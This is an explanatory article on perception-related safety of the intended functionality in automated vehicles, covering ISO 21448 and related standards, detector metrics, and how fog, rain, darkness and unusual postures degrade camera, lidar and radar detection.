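# Perception SOTIF risk in autonomous vehicles: how rain, fog, poor light and unusual postures make learned detectors fail

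## What SOTIF means and why these failures are a risk class of their own

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of road-vehicle safety that deals with systems that cause danger while working exactly as built. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines it in ISO 21448 as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system's specification or performance. The standard applies to driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms for awareness of their surroundings, from automatic emergency braking to full automation. An older series, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions such as hardware faults and software errors. Perception SOTIF risk is the part of SOTIF risk that arises when a vehicle senses and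 interprets its surroundings, a job that developers now largely give to trained neural networks.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. The car has a lidar (light detection and ranging) sensor, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Each echo gives a point in space, and the points from one sweep form a cloud called a frame. The detector, a trained neural network, takes the frame and outputs a box, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score for each object it finds. A software filter then removes doubtful detections, and the motion planner uses the rest to set the car's path and speed. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) examine a lidar detector of cars and point out that when the filter rejects a correct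 detection, the planner gets no information about that car.

If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner has nothing to brake for. The car covers about 14 metres each second, so after two seconds about 12 metres remain. That is roughly the distance needed for hard braking on a dry road, with no allowance for reaction time. A ghost detection, a reported object that is not there, makes the car brake or swerve for nothing, which endangers the driver behind or in the next lane. A wrong class can cause either problem. In an ISO example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. Conversely, a planner given a cyclist labelled "traffic sign" may plan as if the cyclist will stay put.

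Not every such error leads to a hazard. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) note in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that a driving system may supplement a network's output with parallel sensing paths or later processing. These are much less likely to catch an error if its cause affects them too.

### A broken lidar and a lidar in fog

If a transistor in a lidar's laser driver burns out, the pulses stop, the frames come back empty, and a self-test detects the missing current. ISO 26262 has a well-developed method for handling such faults. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm) and controllability, and use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. They then provide diagnostics, redundancy or a safe state appropriate to that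 level.

In fog, a detector can miss a pedestrian even when the lidar has no fault. The droplets scatter the light, so fewer echoes return from the pedestrian and some return from the fog itself. The frame may then hold too few points on the pedestrian for the detector to output a box, even though every component meets its data sheet and every self-test passes. ISO 26262 does not cover this case because, as ISO explains, the series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO 21448 does not make that assumption.

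ISO's overview of hazard causes lists the influence of the surroundings, including weather, under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so which standard applies depends on how the weather causes the hazard. Rainwater that shorts a connector causes a fault, which falls under ISO 26262. Rain on the windscreen can obscure the view of a camera that is working correctly, which falls under ISO 21448. Some hazards fall outside ISO 21448 altogether, such as eye damage from a sensor's laser beam, which has a separate standard, or an attack on the vehicle's software.

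The two central terms of ISO 21448 are functional insufficiency and triggering condition. A functional insufficiency may lie in the specification, such as adaptive cruise control rules that do not define a safe following distance, or in performance, such as a sensor's limited range. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

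Harm requires both a weakness in the detector and a condition that triggers it. For example, a detector's inability to recognise a person lying down can cause harm only when someone is lying on the road. ISO's definitions reflect this dependence. ISO calls a weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency until someone establishes that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and it applies the same rule to potential triggering conditions. Patel and Jung follow this usage when they class rain and far distance as potential triggering conditions for their lidar detector.

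A triggering condition can lead to injury through several steps. It activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, such as the detector, which then produces an output insufficiency, such as an object list that omits the pedestrian. That output, alone or together with bad outputs from other elements, leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Harm follows only if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time. ISO calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if one element's weakness is enough to cause the hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point one if several elements must fail together. A car that brakes on camera detections alone has a single-point insufficiency in its camera network. If the car also has a radar with a separate detector, and either detector can start the brakes, both must miss the pedestrian before the car drives on. However, a false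 detection from either one can then stop the car.

Human supervision adds another link to the chain of events leading to harm. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant at Level 2 of driving automation, where the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch. One triggering condition causes a sensing error and a wrong trajectory, and another stops the cabin camera from detecting an inattentive driver. Harm can occur only if both conditions are present and the driver is not paying attention.

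### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle might meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. "Known" means known to the people doing the analysis, regardless of what the network has learned.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Area 1: an upright pedestrian crosses at noon in dry weather, and tests show reliable detection | Area 4: an odd load on a trailer that nobody thought of, which the detector handles anyway |
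| **Hazardous** | Area 2: low sun blinds the camera at a certain angle, and tests have shown it | Area 3: a combination of posture, clothing and backlight that nobody has tried and that hides a person from the detector |

SOTIF work aims to shrink the two hazardous areas. For a known hazardous scenario (area 2), engineers can write a test, change the design, or exclude the scenario from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, light and speeds the function is designed for. For unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3), they can only search, using long drives, broad simulation and monitoring of vehicles in use. Finding a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a successful remedy then moves it to area 1. Area 3 matters most, but nobody can list its contents, because any scenario on the list would already be known, so engineers can only estimate how large the area still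 is.

### Two groups of triggers, two causes

One useful classification divides triggering conditions for camera-based perception into those of the environment and those of the object. Most environmental triggers occur both naturally and through human activity.

| Group | Kind | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rain | drops and streaks on the lens, haze, splashes, puddles; water from sprinklers or hydrants |
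| | Snow | flakes, snow-covered surfaces; snow thrown up by ploughs |
| | Particles | fog and haze; exhaust, construction dust |
| | Illumination | direct sun, reflections, shadows, darkness; full-beam headlamps, unusual colour of light |
| Object | Appearance | people or vehicles that partly hide each other, graffiti, customised cars |
| | Posture | overturned cars, people lying on the ground, stunts |
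| | Uncommon things | animals, landslips, falling objects |

The errors have two causes. One is sensor degradation, the loss or corruption of the measured signal before any network processes it. The other is limited network capacity, a trained network's limited ability to recognise what its design and training did not prepare it for, whatever its number of parameters. As a first approximation, environment triggers degrade the sensor and object triggers exceed the network's capacity, but an analysis that relies on this pairing will go wrong.

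Willers and colleagues list certain weather conditions, alongside image noise, among the perturbations to which neural networks are brittle, so they treat weather as a weakness of the network too. A photograph of a rainy street at dusk may show a pedestrian plainly to a human viewer, but the detector may still miss her because its training images mostly showed dry streets. Reflections are a clearer example of network failure, because the camera accurately records a car's reflection in a shop window and the network mistakes it for a real car. An unusual posture, by contrast, can limit the data the sensor collects. A person lying flat presents a low, narrow target to a distant lidar, and few pulses strike it, so even a network trained on such postures would have little data to work with.

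Sensor limits and gaps in what a network has learned need different remedies. Training on more rainy images will not recover lidar returns that never reached the sensor. Nor will a network learn what an overturned lorry looks like just because the lidar is better. Both causes often act together, and their effects cannot be separated by an experiment that changes only the weather and counts missed detections.

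### Why engineers treat this as a separate class

A malfunction is a departure from the intended design, so a diagnostic routine can look for it. A lidar in fog and a network processing an image of an unfamiliar posture are both still working as designed, so the routine has no fault to find. ISO points out that a complete and correct description of a scene exists only in simulation. On the road, a vehicle has only what its sensors perceive, so it has nothing to check its perception against.

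This gap shows up when engineers carry over a rating from one standard to the other. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), written at the chip maker Qualcomm, analyses a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways only. Perception wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the car offers the feature. Under ISO 26262 the event rates as severity 2, exposure 2 and controllability 2, which gives "QM", the label below level A, for which ordinary quality management suffices. The paper's SOTIF assessment gives the same severity and controllability, and because both exceed zero, the residual risk must be assessed further. The case is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the residual risk turns out too high. It still shows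 that a component can be rated uncritical under one standard and need work under the other, so a QM rating alone does not justify skipping a component, though the case does not show how often such components cause harm.

Redundancy also gives much less protection against these failures. If two channels are independent and each fails once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. That calculation is invalid for two identical lidars feeding copies of the same network in the same fog bank, because their failures are far from independent. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more, so Abbaspour and colleagues derive a requirement for diverse sensing, though a condition such as fog can impair a camera and a lidar at once.

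A detector can also fail without any warning. Networks trained in the standard way tend to be overconfident, and Willers and colleagues cite a proof that, with a common type of activation function, the probability a network outputs can become arbitrarily high for inputs far from the training data. When the network misses an object, it may output no box, and so no confidence score to check.

Lastly, no list of triggers can be complete. Willers and colleagues describe a long tail of scenarios, each improbable and some of them critical, which would take a practically impossible number of driving hours to capture by chance. Adding many of these scenarios to the test set by hand gives it a different distribution from the data on the road, and test results carry over to the road only if the two distributions match. Engineers also think in terms of weather and objects, whereas the network processes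 pixel values, so a scene that engineers consider rare may not be unusual in its pixel values, and vice versa. The world also changes, and vehicles with new shapes appear, which is why the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on activities after a function has gone into use.

### Is an undertrained network simply a systematic fault?

A sceptic will argue that ISO 26262 already covers these failures. The standard addresses random hardware faults and also systematic faults, which come from the design, exist in every copy and disappear only when someone changes the design. A network trained on too few night scenes fits that description well, because it fails in the same way in every car and retraining fixes it. An ordinary software bug also affects every copy at once, so shared failures are not unique to networks.

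ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but says the measures against them are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those of ISO 26262. There is a better reason to treat the two separately. Engineers find systematic faults by comparing an implementation with its specification, and no complete specification exists for the task "detect pedestrians". Willers and colleagues observe that nobody can specify the appearance of a pedestrian in all its variety well enough for a rule-based program, which is why a learned detector is used in the first place. Engineers therefore cannot make the comparison for most of the inputs that matter.

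The objection is partly right. If a written requirement calls for detecting 99% of pedestrians at night up to 50 metres and the network detects only 90%, "systematic fault" is a reasonable name for the shortfall. Wrong labels in the training data or a bug in the training code are even clearer examples. But the objection doesn't apply to lidar in fog, where nothing in the design process went wrong and retraining can't recover the signal. Each standard therefore covers some of the network's failures. The missing specification and the open-ended list of triggers distinguish the SOTIF failures more than the fact that every copy of a network fails in the same way.

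A newer document makes it less urgent to decide each case. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the risk from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements together. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues ahead of a full standard.) It includes clauses on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems, on classes of root cause and on the safety analysis of datasets. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that it complements the two older standards and replaces neither. According to Patel and Jung, it also requires developers to identify when an AI system meets its safety requirements for only a limited part of the possible inputs, and to report this to those who build the surrounding system. For example, they would report a detector that meets its target in clear weather but not in rain, and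 rain would become a candidate trigger for the SOTIF analysis.

All three documents are due to change. The first edition of ISO 21448, published in June 2022, replaced a 2019 specification, and ISO's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), lists it as "to be revised". ISO/PAS 8800, also in its first edition, was given the same status in February 2026, and the two preliminary follow-up projects on record are listed as abandoned. ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from December 2018, and a third is being drafted. A twelve-week ballot on Part 8 is scheduled to open on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026). UL Solutions' blog post *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024) forecasts that the third edition will be published in 2027, with more guidance on machine learning and on processing training data. That guidance would bring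 more of the training process under functional safety. The draft of Part 8 still excludes the nominal performance of systems from its scope, however, so the lidar in fog remains a matter for ISO 21448.

### How to count a detector's errors

Most tests of detectors report recall or mean average precision, and both depend on a rule for when a box counts as correct. The usual rule sets a minimum intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a human annotator marked a pedestrian with a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the two boxes together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. If the minimum is 0.5, the detection counts as correct. If the box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the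 IoU would be 0.33, and the test would count one false detection and one missed pedestrian even though the detector responded to something there. Lidar boxes are three-dimensional, so IoU is calculated from volumes instead of areas. Patel and Jung also require an IoU of at least 0.5 and allow one match per car, so a second box on the same car counts as wrong.

Suppose a small test set has four annotated pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. As we go through the boxes from most to least confident, recall is the share of the pedestrians found so far, and precision is the share of the boxes so far that are correct.

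| Confidence | Box is | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | correct | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | a ghost | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | a ghost | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A vehicle acts only on those of these boxes whose confidence scores reach a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the planner receives two pedestrians and a ghost, for a recall of 0.50. At 0.3, it also receives the third pedestrian. The fourth is missing at every threshold. If fog lowers a box's score from 0.60 to 0.40, a car with a threshold of 0.5 misses the object even though the network drew the box in the right place.

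Average precision summarizes the table in one number. It averages the precision at the point where each pedestrian is detected, counting zero for any who is missed. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for all classes. If the same detector scores 0.91 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80. mAP50 is calculated with a required IoU of 0.5, and mAP50:95 is averaged over required IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95.

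A detector can have a respectable mAP of 0.80 and still miss one pedestrian in four. The score also covers every possible threshold, while a car runs with the one its developers chose. Willers and colleagues add that the usual metrics don't account for distance, so for a car doing 30 km/h, a pedestrian missed at 500 metres counts as much as one missed directly in front of the bumper. They conclude that such metrics make a network look less safe than it is. The same metrics can equally make a network look safer than it is, because a detector that finds many easy, distant objects loses almost nothing for missing a single near one.

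## How rain, fog and poor light degrade what the sensors measure

Cameras record light arriving from the scene, while radars and lidars send out their own waves and record the echoes, so weather and darkness affect each sensor differently. For much of this interference, engineers can use physics to calculate how much signal reaches the sensor. These calculations are most reliable for fog.

### Fog in a camera image

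Fog droplets scatter light out of its path. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so a share exp(−βd) of a beam survives a distance of d metres, where the extinction coefficient β is larger in denser fog. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Measurement of Visibility*, links β to visibility through the meteorological optical range V, the distance over which a beam falls to 5% of its initial strength. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V, so a visibility of 50 metres means a β of about 0.06 per metre.

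If fog only dimmed the scene, a longer exposure could make up for it. But the droplets also scatter daylight into the camera from the side, and this airlight pushes every object towards the grey of the fog, distant ones most. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, add fog to simulated driving scenes with a standard formula for each pixel:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness of the object in clear air, A is the brightness of fog too deep to see through, and I is the brightness the camera records. Suppose a pedestrian stands against nothing but fog, so that the background has brightness A. She differs from it by I − A = (J − A)·t. Dividing by A gives her contrast:

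C = C₀·exp(−βd)

C₀ is her contrast at very short range. Koschmieder published this law in 1924. In a camera whose pixel values are proportional to the light, fog might have the value 200 and a dark coat at very short range the value 20. With 50 metres' visibility, the coat's value rises to 160 at 25 metres and 191 at 50 metres, where it differs from the fog by only 9 instead of 180.

According to WMO, the law applies only when the object stands against the horizon sky and the light is uniform along the whole line of sight. Streets often fail to meet the first condition. If the pedestrian in the dark coat is 40 metres away, just in front of a wall with a clear-air value of 60, the fog adds the same airlight to both. Her contrast with the wall falls from 67% to about 2%, whereas the simple law would give 6%. The second condition fails at night because a car's headlamps light the nearest fog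 most strongly. Lamps also follow a different law from unlit objects, so a camera may still record a distant car's tail lights when a nearer pedestrian has disappeared.

### Lidar echoes in fog

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of the echo that survives is exp(−2βd). With a visibility of 50 metres, the losses are as follows:

| Distance | Camera contrast left | Lidar echo left |
|---|---|---|
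| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 25 m | 22% | 5% |
| 40 m | 9% | 0.8% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The last column compares each echo with one from the same distance in clear air, so it leaves out the loss due to distance itself. In *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues model the received power from an object at range R as proportional to exp(−2βR)/R². Moving the object from 25 to 50 metres therefore makes the echo 80 times weaker, with a factor of 4 from distance and 20 from fog.

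This formula gives a rough estimate of how far a lidar can reach. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (Li, Duthon and colleagues, 2020) examines a model with a rated range of 200 metres for a surface that reflects 80% of the light. If an echo from that distance is just strong enough to detect, the range in the 50-metre fog is only about 31 metres. For dark clothing that reflects 10%, the range falls from about 71 metres in clear air to about 21 metres in the fog. Hard braking from 50 km/h takes about 12 of those 21 metres, which leaves about two thirds of a second before braking must begin. A stronger laser would help very little, because doubling its power would extend the 31 metres only to 35, and Li and colleagues point out that eye-safety rules limit the power anyway.

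Such results depend on the definition of visibility. Koschmieder took 2% as the lowest contrast a human can detect, while the optical range uses 5%. With 2%, a visibility of 50 metres means a β of 0.078, which leaves 0.04% of the lidar echo at 50 metres instead of 0.25%. Some published lidar models use the 2% value, so the signal at 50 metres may differ sixfold between two studies of "50-metre fog" because of the definition alone.

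### Backscatter

Some of the scattered laser light returns to the lidar, and this backscatter creates false echoes. A solid object returns one short peak, while fog returns light from every depth along the beam. The fog's return is strongest close to the car, where the pulse has lost little power, but not at the sensor itself, because the laser and the receiver often sit side by side and their fields of view overlap only beyond a short distance.

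Hahner and colleagues add the fog's echo to the object's echo and compare the two peaks. In one of their calculations, thick fog produces a higher peak than a solid object 30 metres away. A lidar that reports only the strongest echo of each pulse then records a point in the fog and none on the object, so a single pulse contributes to both a missed object and a possible ghost detection. The ranges of 31 and 21 metres are optimistic for such a lidar because they assume it can pick out a weak echo behind a strong one. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, describes a veil of ghost points near the sensor that can obscure real objects.

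The false points are spread unevenly around the car. Hahner and colleagues show a real fog scene with a hill on one side of the road and open land on the other. The false points appear only on the open side, because the hill's echo is stronger than the fog's. Some lidars can also report the last echo of each pulse, which reduces the false points, but Hahner and colleagues still find many in that mode.

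All these calculations assume uniform fog. *Fog-FWL* (2026) simulates fog whose density varies from point to point, so the total loss depends on the sum of β along each beam. A dense patch between the car and a pedestrian can hide the pedestrian even when average visibility on the road is good. Most weather stations have sensors that measure the optical range, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, but these measure it only at the station, so visibility along a beam may be different.

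### Rain in the air, on the sensor and on the road

Raindrops are typically about a millimetre across, far larger than fog droplets, but there are far fewer of them. Engineers express the resulting signal loss in decibels (dB) per kilometre. A loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the signal's power, and 3 dB leaves about half. For heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, the formulas in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), by Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, give a loss of about 11 dB per kilometre for a 77 GHz radar and 9 for a 905-nanometre lidar. For fog with 50-metre visibility, they give 1.8 for the radar and 334 for the lidar.

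The signal travels 80 metres to a pedestrian 40 metres away and back. Over that distance, the rain weakens the radar echo by about 19% and the lidar echo by about 16%. The fog weakens the radar echo by 3% and the lidar echo by more than 99%.

Sources disagree on how much rain weakens lidar. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, calculate that rain weakens radar slightly more than lidar. However, *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts the loss at about 35 dB per kilometre for lidar and about 10 for radar. The 2021 survey links the lidar figure to visibility below 500 metres, and a fog formula gives nearly the same loss at that distance, so the figure may describe fog-like conditions more than rain. Srivastav and Mandal add that rain is harder to model because the rate of rainfall is a poor guide to drop size.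 Even at 35 dB per kilometre, a lidar echo from an object 40 metres away would lose only about half its power.

Loss in the air is also just the part of the problem that is easiest to calculate. Weihmayr and colleagues treat drops on the sensor, false echoes and changes in an object's reflectivity as secondary effects, which their basic formulas leave out. Rain can affect the sensors in these ways:

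| Effect of rain | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops in the air | streaks, some loss of contrast | weaker echoes, false points | weaker echoes, false points |
| Water on the lens or cover | blurred or distorted patches | blocked or deflected pulses | a beam bent by the water film |
| Spray from vehicles | a dense local veil | weaker echoes, clusters of false points | possible false detections |
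| Wet road | mirror images of lamps and vehicles | missing road points, mirrored objects | little added effect |

A single raindrop close to the lens can degrade a camera image more than thousands in the air. A drop 2 millimetres wide on a windscreen 5 centimetres in front of the camera spans about 2.3°, while a pedestrian half a metre wide at 40 metres spans 0.7°. Because the drop is out of focus, it usually blurs the pedestrian's outline without hiding it completely. It stays in the image until a wiper or the airflow removes it.

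Spray behind a lorry is much denser than the rain that causes it, and it hangs directly in view of a following car's sensors. Lidar pulses that hit the spray can return a cluster of points roughly the size of a real object. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) also lists spray as a possible cause of false radar detections, and reports that water covering a radar can focus its beam in unwanted ways. Ice affects radar less than liquid water does, so the effect of snow depends on how much liquid water it contains.

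Water also changes how objects reflect light. Li and colleagues explain that a thin film of water weakens diffuse reflection, the light that a surface scatters in all directions. Wet clothing therefore returns a weaker lidar echo even when no rain is falling. A smooth, wet road reflects most of the lidar pulse forwards, so the lidar receives few points from the surface. The camera also records mirror images of headlamps below the real ones.

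### Too few photons

Light arrives as separate photons at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, so the signal-to-noise ratio is N/√N = √N. With 10,000 photons the ratio is 100, and with 100 photons it is 10. Amplifying the image does not help, because it amplifies the noise equally. Below a few dozen photons per pixel, noise from the camera's electronics makes the image even worse.

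Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 10% less light than the road behind her. In good light, a road pixel collects 10,000 photons and a coat pixel 9,000. The difference of 1,000 is about seven times the combined noise of the two pixels. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 90, and the difference is smaller than the noise.

A detector can, however, average over many pixels. Averaging over 160 pixels improves the signal-to-noise ratio almost 13 times. A pedestrian 40 metres away fills about that area in an image 1,280 pixels wide with a 100° field of view, the camera format in FogDrive. Her whole silhouette can therefore still stand out clearly at night, while her head and limbs, which cover only a few pixels each, are lost in the noise. At twice the distance she covers a quarter of the area, so averaging over her silhouette helps half as much.

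Photon noise also limits how well software can remove fog. If β and the distance were known exactly, a program could subtract the airlight and divide the rest by t. At 50 metres in the fog described above, t is 0.05, so the division would multiply both the contrast and the noise by 20. Panwar and colleagues likewise conclude that haze-removal software can restore the appearance of what survives in the image but cannot recover what fog has erased.

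### Long exposures and glare

A camera can collect more photons by keeping its shutter open longer, but anything that moves across the image then blurs. During an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, a pedestrian walking across the road at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres, which at 40 metres is less than one pixel in the format above. The car's own rotation causes far more blur. If the car turns a corner at 20° per second, the image shifts by about six pixels during the same exposure, nearly the pedestrian's whole width at that distance. An exposure ten times shorter would remove most of the blur but cut the signal-to-noise ratio to about a third.

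Too much light causes a different loss, because each pixel can hold only a limited charge. Once a pixel is full, any brighter part of the scene is recorded at the same maximum value. Low sun or oncoming headlamps can saturate part of the image, and the detail there is not recorded. Light scattered inside the lens also brightens neighbouring pixels, which reduces contrast. If a coat has a pixel value of 20 and the road behind it 60, adding 150 to both cuts the contrast from 67% to 19%.

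Automatic exposure can make the problem worse. When it shortens the exposure to keep a bright area from saturating, the sensor collects less light from a pedestrian in shadow, who is already dim. Many cameras combine a short and a long exposure to cover a wider range of brightness. If they take the two in succession, a moving person is in a slightly different place in each, and her edges may look doubled or smeared in the combined image.

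A lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark. It even works slightly better there, because sunlight contains near-infrared light that adds to the background noise in the receiver. A low sun shining straight into the receiver can hide weak echoes.

### What radar keeps and what it lacks

Radar also emits its own signal, so darkness and glare do not affect it. Its advantage in fog comes from its wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres in diameter, according to Panwar and colleagues, which is at least a hundred times smaller than the radar wavelength, so they scatter radar very little. They strongly scatter a lidar's near-infrared light because its wavelength is comparable to their size. Raindrops approach the radar wavelength in size, so rain weakens radar more than fog does.

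The long wavelength also limits how finely a radar can distinguish directions. The smallest angle it can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna array. An array 10 centimetres wide can resolve a little over 2°. To match a lidar's 0.1°, the array would have to be more than 2 metres wide, which is wider than most cars.

Srivastav and Mandal list angular resolutions of 1° to 4° for automotive radars and 0.1° to 0.2° horizontally for lidars. At 40 metres, 4° spans 2.8 metres, 1° spans 0.7 metres and 0.1° spans 7 centimetres. A radar with 4° resolution may merge a pedestrian with a parked van beside her, because the van's echo is far stronger. It can still separate them if they differ in distance or speed. Older automotive radars do not measure height, so a sign above the road and a stopped car under it can look alike in their data.

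| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | brightness and colour | distance | distance and approach speed |
| Detail | fine | fine, but sparse at long range | coarse |
| Dense fog | heavy loss of contrast | heavy loss of echoes, false near points | hardly affected |
| Darkness | noise and blur | unaffected | unaffected |

Each radar echo gives a direct measurement of how quickly the object and the car are approaching each other. Srivastav and Mandal argue that false echoes from raindrops therefore matter less for radar, since most are nearly stationary and do not resemble moving objects. But a filter that discards stationary echoes may also discard a pedestrian crossing at a right angle directly ahead, because the car approaches her at almost exactly its own speed, as it would a lamp post. The swing of her arms and legs does add a faint pattern that some radars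 can detect.

Radar can detect an object ahead in fog when a camera and a lidar detect nothing, which matters in the dispute over vehicles that rely on cameras alone. Telling whether the object is a pedestrian, a bin or a drain cover is much harder, because radar returns only a few coarse points.

### From lost signal to missed object

In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe how dense fog can weaken the signal, which degrades the raw data and removes features of the object, so that the recognition algorithm fails. The formulas cover only the start of this chain, and Xing and colleagues consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical.

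Li and colleagues can express the power of a returning lidar pulse as a formula, but they treat the sensor's internal signal processing as a black box. They conclude that it is hardly possible to derive an exact formula for the lidar's ranging performance in fog, so they use measurements, which can also capture the secondary effects of weather.

Even a perfect prediction of the sensor data would not establish how much degradation makes a given network fail. The 5% threshold in the definition of visibility is based on human sight and cannot be assumed to apply to a neural network. Weihmayr and colleagues count a pedestrian as detected if a lidar places at least 10 recurring points on the pedestrian, or a radar at least one. These thresholds are reasonable for comparing sensors, but a particular network may need 30 points, or only five if they fall in the right places.

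An experiment by Panwar and colleagues shows how much a camera detector's performance in fog depends on its training. They trained one detector on clear images and another of the same type on foggy ones, then tested both on the same simulated images of dense fog with 50 metres' visibility. The detector trained on clear images found 25% of the annotated vehicles, with a mean average precision of 0.272, while the one trained on foggy images found 59%, with a mean average precision of 0.647.

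## Why a trained network fails on things it has not learned

Panwar and colleagues tested two detectors on identical images of dense fog, and one found more than twice as many vehicles as the other. Because the images were the same, only the detectors' training can explain the difference. SOTIF engineers attribute such a gap to limited network capacity, but "capacity" means something different in learning theory, and the right remedy depends on which meaning applies.

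### Two meanings of capacity

In learning theory, a network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. For a detector, these functions map images to boxes. The detector's design, including its size and input resolution, determines this range, and training selects one function from it. The number of parameters is often used as a rough measure of capacity. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) varies capacity by comparing image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters.

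A network's ability to recognise things depends partly on its training data. *SOTIF Entropy* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) links the limits of this ability to the amount of training data, because performance typically drops in rare scenes and on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the network trained on.

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) distinguish approximation error, the gap between the truth and the best function the network could represent, from estimation bias, the gap between that best function and what training produces on average. A larger network reduces approximation error, but they argue that this error vanishes for many modern networks, which can approximate almost any function. They therefore consider estimation bias the more neglected problem. They count a mismatch between training data and later inputs as another source of error.

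Testing a detector on its own training images gives a rough indication of why it misses pedestrians. If it misses them even in those images, the network may be too small or its input too coarse. If it finds them there but misses similar people in new images, the training data are the more likely cause.

Both limits appear in a detector of small drones filmed from the ground. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained the detector on frames shrunk from 1,920 to 640 pixels in width. A drone 30 pixels wide shrinks to 10, and more training data cannot restore the lost detail. When they gave the same network larger frames, which held more detail but were at a scale it had never trained on, its recall for small drones in clear air fell from 0.947 to 0.917.

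*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) compares three sizes of one detector and finds that the larger ones generally do slightly better in fog. The share of foggy images in the training set matters more than detector size.

### Rare cases and shifted data

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error, or loss, so rare cases have little influence. Suppose a training set contains 100,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom are lying on the road. If the network gives each of those 20 a 1% probability of being a pedestrian, the loss for each is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, under a common loss function. If the average loss for the other pedestrians is 0.05, the 20 account for less than 2% of the total. Reducing the loss on the other pedestrians by 2% would lower the average more than learning to recognise everyone on the ground.

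A large network can also fit those 20 examples, but perhaps only by using details peculiar to the images, such as a particular kerb, in which case it may fail to detect the twenty-first person.

A case can be common on the road but rare in training, a mismatch called distribution shift. It can occur even in ordinary scenes. Willers and colleagues give the example of a camera whose position or angle varies between vehicle models or through manufacturing tolerances, so that every object appears from a slightly different viewpoint than in the training images.

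Careless testing can hide such gaps. Willers and colleagues warn that consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a test set that shares recordings with the training set overstates a network's performance. In a study by Levy Birkental and colleagues, a clear-weather detector had an mAP50:95 of about 0.70 on clips from the same videos as its training data, but 0.57 on separate videos. The separate videos may also have been harder, although the drones in them were slightly larger.

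### Texture, context and a fixed list of classes

Willers and colleagues stress that networks learn correlations in their data rather than causal relationships. If most pedestrians in the training images stand upright on a pavement, vertical edges and paving texture help to predict a pedestrian. The training loss does not distinguish these cues from the person. Someone kneeling in the middle of a lane lacks both cues, so the network may miss them even in perfect light.

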